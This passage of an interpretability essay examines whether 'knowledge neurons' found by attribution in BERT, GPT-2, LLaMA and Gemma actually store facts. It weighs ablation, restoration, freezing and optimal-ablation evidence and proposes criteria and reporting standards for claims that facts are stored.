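They take this as a sign that the edited weights hold associations between words rather than knowledge. The reversed question is a weaker test of storage than it looks, because a model could store each direction separately. If an MLP layer returns "Ottawa" when its input represents Canada, a question that starts from Rome gives it a different input, so changing the layer's response to Canada needn't change its response to Rome. The failure with "tooth pain" is stronger evidence, but an edit made after training may also be narrower than what the model learned from thousands of texts.

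### Do the neurons respond to the fact or to the answer word?

Dai and colleagues' paraphrase filter does not remove a neuron that promotes the word "Dublin" regardless of context, because all paraphrases of the fact have the same answer. The plural neuron passed a stricter version of this filter, which used 1,000 contexts instead of about nine.

Their better evidence is that mean activation was 0.485 on texts containing both entities of a fact and 0.019 on texts containing only the head entity. They collected 210,217 texts of the first kind and 266,020 of the second through Bing. They masked the answer in the first kind and a random word in the second. So the two groups differ both in whether the text tends to state the fact and in whether BERT has to predict the answer word. A neuron that became active whenever "Dublin" was the likely word for the blank would produce the same difference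 in activation.

Some of their examples are evidence against such a simple cue. For each of three facts, they list the two texts with the highest activation and the two with the lowest, all with the same head entity and masked answer. The neurons for Cao Yunding's birthplace averaged 3.58 on a sentence that says he was born in Shanghai and −0.31 on one that calls him a Shanghai Shenhua midfielder, though "Shanghai" is the masked word in both. The neurons for Kuwait's continent averaged 6.63 on a sentence that places the country in Asia and −0.59 on one about a company called Noor Asia.

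The neurons therefore don't respond to the answer word alone. They might still respond to the relation, since phrases such as "was born in" occur only in the high-activation texts. They might also respond to the probability BERT already assigns to the answer, which would be higher in those texts too. The texts compared are the extremes for three facts, not averages over the dataset.

The average overlaps, 1.23 neurons for two facts with the same relation and 0.09 for two with different relations, have a similar limitation. Comparing the right pairs of facts could separate the three possibilities:

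| Pair of facts | If neurons hold facts | If they promote an answer word | If they respond to a relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Ireland, capital of France | Few shared | Few shared | Many shared |
| Capital of Ireland, birthplace of James Joyce | Few shared | Many shared | Few shared |
| Continent of Kuwait, continent of Japan | Few shared | Many shared | Many shared |

The average of 1.23 combines pairs like those in the first and third rows. The average of 0.09 covers pairs with different relations, most of which also have different answers, so it is weak evidence about the second row. The second row matters most here, but Dai and colleagues don't report a figure for it. Their figures do rule out one version of the token-expression account for BERT, in which the same few general-purpose neurons support every answer.

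### Relation neurons, broad neurons and features

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found neurons that affect many facts sharing a relation. It selected the neurons using one set of facts and tested them on others with the same relation but different entities. Deactivating more of these neurons damaged recall of more facts. Since the test facts played no part in the selection, the neurons must carry something general about the relation, such as what kind of answer it calls for. However, some groups of neurons served two relations that were not closely linked. A relation neuron would help the model recall facts without storing any one of them, and removing it would leave intact whatever connects a subject with its answer.

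*The Knowledge Microscope* tested specificity in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, a newer model. The experimenters chose five relations, located the neurons for their facts, and fed the model batches of 2,591 facts in which the share belonging to those relations rose from 0% to 100%. If the neurons were specific, their mean activation should have started near zero and risen steadily. It was already well above zero when the batch contained no relevant facts, and it varied little as their share rose. In BERT, by contrast, activation on unrelated text was near zero. The comparison isn't exact, because the Gemma-2 test used another search method and pooled the neurons of five relations.

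The same paper compared neurons with features, which are directions in a model's activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to separate. Features were far more selective in the batch test. Ablating features taken from the residual stream after the MLP lowered the correct answer's probability by about 85%, around 1.9 times as much as ablating neurons. Gemma-2 may represent facts in a fairly specific form that doesn't correspond to single neurons. But the residual stream after a layer also contains everything that attention and all earlier layers have added, so the 85% drop doesn't show that the MLP stores the facts.

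*Darkness Visible* goes further and describes the knowledge neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small as routing neurons that adjust predictions made elsewhere. Across 20 factual prompts, an average of 7.3 of the top 20 neurons by attribution score belonged to a group of 27 general-purpose neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, with answers as different as Paris and Jupiter.

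In their search for grammar neurons in GPT-2, Niu and colleagues had already identified four of these eight: neurons 1611, 2044 and 2910 for masculine pronouns, and neuron 2173 for singular verbs. Attribution credits these neurons with gender or verb number as well as with the capital of France, so they can hardly be specific to that capital. This is the most direct evidence that attribution finds something other than stored facts in GPT-2's last layer.

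The ablation in *Darkness Visible* is harder to interpret. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the correct answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points. Zeroing neurons with positive attribution scores should normally lower it, so either the ranking ignored the sign of the scores or the neurons behave very differently together than alone. Ablating attention heads lowered the probability, as expected if attention supplies the answer, but only by 1.4 points. The paper covers one layer of one small model and leaves open whether its conclusion applies to BERT. The low overlap between relations in BERT suggests it may not.

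### Query localization

*Knowledge Localization*, a 2024 paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, comes from researchers who had defended knowledge neurons in their work on degeneracy. They keep the idea that neurons store knowledge but object to assigning each fact a fixed set. If a fact had such a set, different wordings of a question should lead the search to the same neurons. They measured this with a consistency score:

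$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

They computed the score for 27,610 facts in three models and called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. These are the results with the search method of Dai and colleagues, without its paraphrase filter:

| Model | Inconsistent facts | Their average score | Average score of the other facts |
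|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 60% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 84% | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Two other attribution methods gave similar results, and in LLaMA-3 all three methods classed 77% of the facts as inconsistent. Even the facts classed as consistent have low scores. Averaged over both groups, the score is about 0.13 for GPT-2 and 0.05 for LLaMA-3. In LLaMA-3, then, roughly one in twenty of the neurons located for one wording of a fact is located again for a second wording.

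A low score doesn't rule out a stable core, however. Suppose a fact has nine wordings, and for each one the search returns the same 4 neurons plus 10 that are specific to that wording. That makes $4 + 9 \times 10 = 94$ distinct neurons, so the score is 4/94, or about 0.04. The fact would count as inconsistent even though all nine wordings share four neurons. The paraphrase filter in the original method is meant to find such a core.

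The interventions provide better evidence. *Knowledge Localization* erased neurons by setting their weights to zero and counted how often the model failed on the original wording and on the other wordings. It compared three sets of neurons: those found for the original wording, those found for any wording, and a "steady" set with high and even activation across wordings. The table covers only inconsistent facts.

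| Model | Neurons erased | Original wording fails | Other wordings fail | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Original wording | 50% | 9% | 97% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | Any wording | 65% | 60% | 70% | 202% |
| GPT-2 | Steady | 55% | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Original wording | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Any wording | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Steady | 34% | 30% | 88% | 9% |

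Erasing the neurons located for one wording made LLaMA-3 fail on that wording in 34% of cases, but on other wordings of the same fact in only 4%. For consistent facts, the two figures were nearly equal, at 28% and 30%. So for many facts, the located neurons are tied to a particular wording more than to the fact, as the token-expression account predicts. If they stored the fact itself, erasing them should affect every wording.

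The steady set complicates this conclusion. Erasing it in LLaMA-3 disrupted 30% of the other wordings while raising perplexity by only 9%, so many "inconsistent" facts seem to depend on some neurons that several wordings share. Erasing all the neurons selected for any wording disrupted slightly more but did much more general damage. The researchers used all the wordings to select the steady set, which gives it an advantage over a set selected from one. Still, the results of their own remedy suggest that recalling a fact involves a part common to several wordings and a part specific to the question.

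They replace the fixed set with query localization, the idea that the query, rather than the fact, determines which neurons matter and that attention selects those neurons. To test the role of attention, they found positions in the text that receive a lot of attention from a given head, then weakened or strengthened that attention. Weakening it greatly reduced the activation of the query's own knowledge neurons, hardly changed the activation of neurons for other wordings or random neurons, and made the correct answer less probable. Strengthening it had a smaller effect on the answer. They infer that attention selects knowledge but doesn't store it.

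The measurement doesn't establish whether attention selects a stored fact or delivers an answer that an earlier component has already retrieved. A knowledge neuron near the end of the prompt can respond to "Ireland" only if attention brings it that information, so cutting off the information would lower its activation in either case. The smaller effect of strengthening doesn't distinguish the two either, because a component that already delivers a full answer has little left to add. The criterion for selecting positions was also lenient. It included any position that received more than 0.3 times the average attention, which may have covered much of the prompt.

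### From a stable answer to the absence of storage

Niu and colleagues also conclude that the knowledge isn't in those neurons, because ablating them reversed few of the model's choices and many edits failed. This follows only if nothing else can supply the answer after the ablation, and if neurons that held the fact would contribute more than the answer's lead over the alternatives. The first condition would be false if the model had backups or repaired the damage.

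Backups and repair weaken this argument only to the extent that they are common for knowledge neurons. The evidence for both is thin, so naming a mechanism that might have preserved the answer isn't enough to dismiss the argument. Still, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that recall doesn't depend on these four or so neurons alone. They may still hold part of the fact.

Niu and colleagues hold that MLP neurons do store patterns of token expression, because suppressing the plural neuron shifts the probabilities of plural words. But BERT still chose the right grammatical form in at least 94% of cases. If an unchanged answer meant that the neurons don't store a fact, it would also mean that they don't store the plural pattern. And if a shift in probability is enough to show that they store the pattern, the 29% fall measured for facts should count too. The size of the effect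 can distinguish facts from patterns only if both are held to the same standard.

*MLPs are Hebbians* takes the opposing view and cites different evidence, from studies of how many facts a model can learn. These studies find that trained models store facts at the best rate that theory allows as the models grow. A model that answers without access to a text must hold the information somewhere in its weights, and the studies suggest that it does so efficiently. They do not show whether the few neurons that attribution identifies hold that information.

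### From a likeness with grammar to the absence of knowledge

The argument also relies on a similarity between grammatical and factual neurons. The same search finds both, with similar scores in BERT, and the grammatical neurons follow word statistics. Niu and colleagues infer that neither kind holds knowledge. But the similarity alone is equally consistent with both kinds holding knowledge, in the sense that many linguists describe a speaker's command of grammatical agreement as knowledge of a language.

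Niu and colleagues use a demanding standard for knowledge. Someone who knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada also accepts that Canada's capital is Ottawa, and someone who knows that dentists treat toothaches knows that they treat tooth pain. A state that changes under one wording but not another doesn't meet this standard. Dai and colleagues count a fact as known if the model fills in the blank correctly, and they acknowledge that it's an open question whether a model can use its stored knowledge more generally, for example in reasoning. A reliable pattern that leads from "The capital of Ireland is" to "Dublin" would count as knowledge for Dai and colleagues but not for Niu and colleagues.

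The two groups therefore disagree less about BERT than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that a few neurons shift the probability of the answer, and both sets of results are consistent with neurons contributing to particular words in particular contexts. They differ over whether to call such a contribution a stored fact. Experiments can show whether a neuron's influence extends to new wordings, reversed questions and other facts with the same answer, but how far it must extend to count as knowledge is a matter of definition.

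## What tests and what effect sizes would show storage

An ordinary ablation can't distinguish the four explanations, because all of them predict a small loss. Their predictions differ when an experimenter also ablates other neurons, stops later layers from responding, or asks about another fact with the same answer.

### One small loss, four possible causes

In an invented example, a model gives "Dublin" log-odds of 4 as the capital of Ireland, a probability of 0.982. An attribution method identifies four neurons. Ablating them lowers the log-odds by 0.5, so the probability falls to 0.971 and the model still answers "Dublin".

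If a second set of neurons backs up the first, ablating the second set alone also lowers the answer's score by 0.5, but ablating both sets lowers it by 4. If later layers compensate, ablating the four neurons while holding those layers at their intact outputs lowers the score by 3. If attribution has found too few neurons, 70 others each contribute 0.05, and the drop grows steadily to 4 as the experimenter ablates them. If the neurons only promote the word "Dublin", ablating them also lowers the score by 0.5 on "James Joyce was born in ____", which has the same answer but tests a different fact.

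The table gives the predicted loss in log-odds for each test, except in the last row, which gives a gain.

| Test | Backups | Compensation | Too few neurons found | No storage | Run on knowledge neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the four neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ablate them with a second set | 4 | About the sum of the two losses | 0.7 for four more neurons | About the sum of the two losses | Yes, in probabilities |
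| Ablate them with later layers frozen | 0.5 or less | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Remove other supporting neurons one by one | Jumps to 4 when the second set fails | Depends on the later layers | Rises by 0.05 each time | Rises on the Joyce prompt too | Partly |
| Ablate the four on the Joyce prompt | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Restore the four in a corrupted run | Gain of 3.5 | Gain of 0.5 to 3 | Gain of 0.5 | Gain of 0.5, also on the Joyce prompt | No |

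The backup column assumes that both sets are active in the intact run. A backup in a later layer that stays inactive until the first set fails would also raise the loss in the freezing test, so that test can't distinguish it from other kinds of compensation. Real facts may also combine several of these patterns.

Researchers have run the joint test on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. Ablating all of a fact's neuron sets did much more damage than ablating some of them, but the results are in probabilities, which can exaggerate the difference. Studies of newer models have removed growing numbers of neurons, but they ranked the neurons by importance to a whole task and measured accuracy instead of log-odds. The freezing results are for attention heads rather than neurons.

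No published experiment on BERT seems to have compared facts that share an answer word. The nearest equivalent is the multiple-choice test on Llama 2-7B, where the answer is an option letter. Zeroing the knowledge neurons for exam questions did about as much damage on unrelated questions as on the original ones, which is close to the prediction in the no-storage column.

### Searching again after an ablation

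Joint ablation requires a second set of components to remove along with the first, and the original attribution scores may not identify one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* offers a way to find it. Its main test case is the name task in GPT-2 Small, on prompts where the right name leads by 2.57 logits. Removing the three main name-mover heads lowers that lead by only 0.28. Removing the eight known backup heads as well lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of all the heads' individual effects.

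To find such backups without knowing them in advance, the method removes a starting set $S$ and scores every other component $u$ by

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{intact})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much ablating $u$ changes the model's output distribution. An irrelevant component has little effect in either state. One that always matters has a similar effect in both, so it doesn't score high either.

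The paper proves that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing, so no score based on those quantities can distinguish them. The attribution score for knowledge neurons, as printed by Dai and colleagues, is one such score. In GPT-2 Small, the best attribution method that used only the intact model ranked a backup above another head 66.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for growth.

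A faster, approximate version subtracts gradient-based scores taken before the removal from those taken after it, and it did almost as well, at 93.8%. For knowledge neurons, that would mean suppressing a fact's known neurons, running the search again and subtracting the original scores. The exact version needs two runs per candidate, or about 74,000 runs per prompt for the MLP neurons of BERT-base. Dai and colleagues' running times imply that this would take about eight minutes, so the exact version is practical for a model of that size.

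The new components might appear simply because any serious damage changes which components matter. To test this, the researchers picked, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the answer and in overall change to the output. When they removed one of these sets instead, growth ranked the known backups above other heads only 40% of the time, so the search does respond to which heads are missing. It is much less reliable outside this well-studied case. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads, growth correlated positively with separately measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

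Ablating neurons one group at a time can also miss backups when there is more than one. If two dormant sets can each replace the first set, ablating either of them after the first is gone still changes little, because the other can take over. The effect of ablating either set therefore doesn't grow much once the first is removed.

### Restoring neurons in a corrupted run

An experimenter can also do the reverse of ablation, using a corrupted run in which the model reads a prompt with a different answer, such as "The capital of Portugal is ____". The experimenter sets the neurons to the activations they had on the Ireland prompt and measures how much support for Dublin increases. Interchangeable sets of neurons can't mask each other's effects in this test, because none of them is already supporting Dublin in the corrupted run.

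Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways components can combine, named after logic gates. The table applies them to two sets of components that together supply log-odds of 4.

| How the sets combine | Loss from removing one set in the clean run | Gain from restoring one set in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 4 |
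| Their effects add (ADDER) | 2 | 2 |
| Both are needed (AND) | 4 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that a complete account of a mechanism requires both removal and restoration tests, because removal misses sets that can replace each other and restoration misses sets that only work together. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) similarly recommends counting a component as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour.

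Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the gap between the two tests. Let $Y$ be the answer's score. The first subscript is 1 if the rest of the model reads the clean prompt and 0 if it reads the corrupted one, and the second subscript does the same for the component under study. Then

$$\text{interaction} = \underbrace{(Y_{11} - Y_{10})}_{\text{loss from removal}} - \underbrace{(Y_{01} - Y_{00})}_{\text{gain from restoration}}$$

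In the hypothetical backup case, removing the component causes a drop of 0.5 and restoring it causes a gain of 3.5, so the interaction is −3. A negative value means the component contributes less when the rest of the model is working normally.

One name mover in GPT-2 Small closely resembles the invented case. Removing its signal from the clean run subtracts 0.29 logits, while restoring it in the corrupted run adds 2.58. It ranks twelfth among the model's 144 heads by the first measure and first by the second. So removing a component can make little difference even when that component has a strong ability to produce the answer.

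A negative interaction doesn't identify what makes up for the component, though. Three backup heads that behave like name movers had negative interactions, yet their effects changed by no more than 0.02 when the researchers ablated the name movers. Another head had a small interaction of −0.07, but its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 in the same ablation. The interaction shows that a head's effect depends on the rest of the model, but finding out which part requires a joint ablation.

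The result also depends on the corrupted prompt. When that prompt only swapped the two names, rankings by removal and by restoration had a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it fell to 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction tends to shrink when the two prompts produce similar activations. A test of stored facts that changes very little in the prompt could therefore miss backups. This framework has no restoration test that corresponds to zeroing a neuron, because there may be no prompt that produces that zero.

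### Freezing later components and grading the dose

The freezing test repeats an ablation while holding later components at the outputs they had in the intact model, as Gupta and colleagues did with attention heads. In the made-up compensation example, the loss is 3 when the later layers are frozen and 0.5 when they are free to respond, so those layers restored 2.5 of the 3, or 83%.

Freezing everything also blocks any later neurons that pass the signal on, so a neuron that acts entirely through a later one would show no loss at all. Freezing one layer or one group of suspected backups at a time is more informative. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, freezing the eight known backups after removing the three name movers caused a further loss of 0.57 logits, twice the loss from removing the name movers. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth caused a loss of 0.90. For eight random heads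 the loss was 0.27, with so much variation that it could be zero.

A graded test sets the neurons to several levels, such as 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their ordinary activation, and plots the log-odds of the answer at each level. A straight line suggests that the neurons' effects add up or that later units respond in proportion. A flat stretch followed by a steep fall suggests that something can make up for a partial loss but not a complete one. Averaging over many facts can smooth out this bend, so each fact needs its own curve.

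With two candidate sets, the experimenter can also lower both together. If a later unit responds to their sum and levels off at about the signal one set provides, halving both has an effect of 0.5, the same as removing one completely. If the second set stays inactive until the first fails completely, halving the first should reveal little compensation from the second.

Such curves could also show a unit that becomes active only under ablation, which would contradict Ahmad and colleagues' account of repair.

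### Which value should replace the activation

The tests so far look for support that an ordinary ablation hides, but an ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can do damage. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing adds misleading information, for instance by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by creating a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

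Their method limits spoofing by choosing the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's ordinary output on prompt $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Fixing the component at a constant removes all the information it provides about the prompt. The loss from the best constant can never exceed the average loss from zero, mean or resample ablation over the same prompts. Zero and the mean are also constants, and resampling chooses a constant at random, so its average loss can't be lower than the loss from the best constant.

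On the name task in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation of the median attention head or MLP layer did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from the replacement value rather than the missing information. The difference may be smaller for knowledge neurons, whose average activation on unrelated text is near zero, but nobody seems to have checked. If the difference isn't smaller for them, the 29% fall in BERT overstates what the neurons contribute.

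To apply the method to a single fact, the experimenter would have to choose the constant using many facts with the same relation and then measure the loss on one of them. If all the prompts ask for the capital of Ireland, the best constant is probably close to the neuron's ordinary activation on those prompts, so the ablation removes almost nothing. A constant chosen using many countries represents a typical capital city and no longer carries the signal for Dublin.

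### How neurons can hold a fact that survives without them

The argument that small effects show an absence of storage assumes that a cause is something without which the outcome wouldn't have happened. Mueller illustrates the weakness of this assumption with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and both rocks hit and shatter it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so under this assumption neither throw caused it to break.

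Philosophers call this overdetermination. The term usually refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to (*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, 2017). Two sets of neurons that are each sufficient to produce "Dublin" would fit this definition. Ablating either set alone would leave the answer unchanged, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither holds the fact.

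In a related case called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, and Billy's then flies through the space where the bottle was. Suzy's throw caused the break, even though Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later if hers had missed. A dormant backup corresponds to Billy's throw, which is why Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

McGrath and colleagues ran into the same problem when ablating whole layers. They ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that had the effect in the intact model or with the circuits that take over after its ablation. They suggest that Joseph Halpern's work on actual causality might help answer this. Actual causality concerns what caused a particular event, rather than what generally causes events of that kind. Halpern's definition, developed with Judea Pearl, allows partial interventions, which change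 some variables and leave others undisturbed.

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's never touches it. If we hold that last fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as the cause. The freezing test follows the same reasoning. It ablates the neurons while holding the backup that would have replaced them at the output it gives when nothing is ablated.

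When both rocks hit the bottle together, removing the other throw while holding Billy's rock fixed doesn't show that the other throw mattered, because Billy's rock still breaks the bottle. The bottle stays whole only if both throws are removed, so one can treat the pair as the cause and each throw as part of it. The equivalent test for neurons is to ablate both sets together. A loss of 0.5 from ablating one set is then compatible with storage, provided that the loss from ablating both is far larger than the sum of the two single losses.

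It is less clear whether this situation occurs in language models. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had documented preemption but had not yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that effects in networks are more often additive. Chen, Cao and colleagues found a jump in GPT-2 when they suppressed all of a fact's sets, which suggests overdetermination, but this is uncertain because the logit measurements are missing. The philosophical argument shows that a small effect doesn't rule out storage, but it gives no reason to assume that a particular fact has several sufficient sets.

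A definition that allows changes elsewhere in the model can also count too many neurons as causes. In the invented case with 70 weak neurons, an experimenter could remove some of them until Dublin led by only 0.03 logits. Removing any remaining neuron that adds 0.05 to the lead would then change the answer. That neuron contributes to the answer, but no one would say it stores the fact on its own.

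### Why no single percentage can serve

The invented loss of 0.5 fits all four explanations, so no cut-off for the loss from one ablation could separate them. Raising the cut-off would exclude sets of neurons that have backups, and lowering it would include neurons that promote "Dublin" in every context. Mueller criticises interpretability methods more generally for measuring effects on a continuous scale and then using an arbitrary threshold to decide which components count as causes.

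A claim of storage needs several measurements, each in log-odds with the flip rate beside it:

| Criterion | What to measure in log-odds | Flip rate to report | Result that would support storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Loss from ablating the set alone and jointly with other candidates | Correct answers lost | A large joint loss |
| Sufficiency | Gain from restoring the set in a corrupted run | Answers that become the fact's answer | A gain close to the joint loss |
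| Specificity | Loss on other facts with the same answer, relation or subject | Correct answers lost on those facts | A much smaller loss than on the fact itself |
| Generality | Loss on wordings that played no part in the search | Correct answers lost on those wordings | About the same loss as on the original wordings |
| Relative size | Loss from matched sets and from the whole layer | Correct answers lost in each case | Far more than matched sets, and a large part of the layer's effect |

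Sufficiency is the easiest criterion to meet by accident, because any neuron whose value vector points towards "Dublin" can produce that word if an experimenter activates it strongly enough. The experimenter should therefore restore each neuron only to an activation it reaches on the Ireland prompt. Even then, the result is weak evidence of storage unless the set of neurons also passes the specificity test.

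Specificity and generality are harder to meet, and they bear most directly on the dispute between Dai and colleagues and Niu and colleagues. A set of neurons holds something narrower than the fact if ablating it affects "The capital of Ireland is" but not a new wording, and something broader if ablating it affects Joyce's birthplace, also Dublin, just as much. For a fair comparison, each test should ablate the same neurons with the same replacement value. If neurons serve several facts, as the degeneracy explanation proposes, some loss on unrelated facts is acceptable, but it shouldn't be concentrated on facts with the same answer word.

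The relative size of the effect should be measured against neurons from the same layer that have similar activations and also support the answer, because random neurons are too easy a comparison. The 16 matched sets of heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* are a good example. Ablating them damaged the output as much as ablating the heads under study, but didn't reveal the backups.

The effect of ablating a set of neurons can also be compared with the effect of ablating its whole layer, though the set's effect can be larger. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit in GPT-2 Small lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 logits, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit gone, the other heads shifted the output towards the wrong name, so ablating them too made the drop smaller. A set of neurons can likewise account for more than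 100% of its layer's effect, so it is better to report both effects than only their ratio.

### Where zero lies, and when answers flip

A joint loss of 4 lowers the log-odds of "Dublin" from 4 to zero. That is still a probability of 0.5, far higher than a model with no information about Ireland would give. The same prompt with an invented country provides a baseline. If the probability of "Dublin" there is 0.005, the log-odds are −5.3, and the model's knowledge of Ireland accounts for a difference of 9.3. The joint ablation removes 43% of this difference and ablating the first set alone removes 5%, so something outside both sets must still connect Ireland with Dublin.

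The flip rate would not reveal any of this. Suppose Cork has half the probability that Dublin doesn't have. Dublin then leads by 4.7 logits in the intact model. If only Dublin's logit changes, even the joint loss of 4 logits leaves Dublin first, with a probability of 0.50 to Cork's 0.25. A study of many facts like this one would report a flip rate of zero, whichever explanation was true.

Flip rates still belong beside the log-odds, because they show whether an intervention changes the model's answer. They are easier to interpret when facts are grouped by their original lead. If an ablation causes a loss of 0.5, it should flip most answers with a lead below 0.5 and hardly any others. If it also flips answers with leads of 3 or 4, it must also be making their competitors more likely.

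A reader can check all this only if the study gives the starting log-odds and the answer's lead over the runner-up for each fact, the number of neurons ablated, the replacement value, and the prompts used for selection and for testing. The study should also report the loss for each fact, because a mean loss of 0.5 could come from a loss of 0.5 on every fact or from a loss of 5 on a tenth of them and none on the rest. In the second case, attribution would have found something important for only that tenth.

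We can conclude that neurons contribute to recalling a fact if ablating them reliably harms that fact more than the control facts, and more than ablating matched neurons does. The stronger claim, that the neurons hold the fact, requires that ablating them together with any backups removes most of the difference between the real country and the invented one, on wordings not used to find the neurons. The 2021 results on BERT come close to supporting the first claim, but the experiments didn't test new wordings or facts that share an answer. No result so far supports the second claim for a set of about four neurons.

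### Results that would count against storage

Storage can be refuted even though it is compatible with a small effect, because any backup proposed to explain that effect has testable consequences. In the invented case, suppose that freezing later layers leaves the loss at 0.5, a new search finds no neurons whose effect has grown, and restoring the four neurons in a corrupted run adds only 0.5. The four neurons then contribute only about 0.5, and the rest of the log-odds comes from elsewhere. If the Joyce prompt also loses 0.5, the neurons don't hold even a part that is specific to the fact.

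The search for backups also needs a limit, because an experimenter can keep suppressing a set of neurons, finding others that have become more important and suppressing those too. Someone who claims that a fact is stored in a few small sets should say in advance how many sets and how many neurons that means. The claim is false if the model still gives the right answer until a tenth of its neurons are suppressed, and by then its answers about other countries' capitals have worsened as much as its answer about Ireland's. The model must still hold the information somewhere in its weights, so this result would refute only the claim that a few small sets store it.

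Testing different wordings of a fact could also refute storage. For many facts in LLaMA-3, the erasure results already count against storage in the neurons found for a single wording. A fair test of the "steady" neurons, which several wordings share, would use wordings that were not used to select them.

Even neurons with large effects on every wording may not store the fact. The neurons could meet all five criteria if an earlier layer retrieves "Dublin" and they only pass it on. An experimenter can test for this by checking whether the residual stream already favours Dublin over other capitals just before it reaches the neurons. If it favours Dublin as strongly there as it does after them, the retrieval happened earlier, and the weights that connect Ireland with Dublin are somewhere else.
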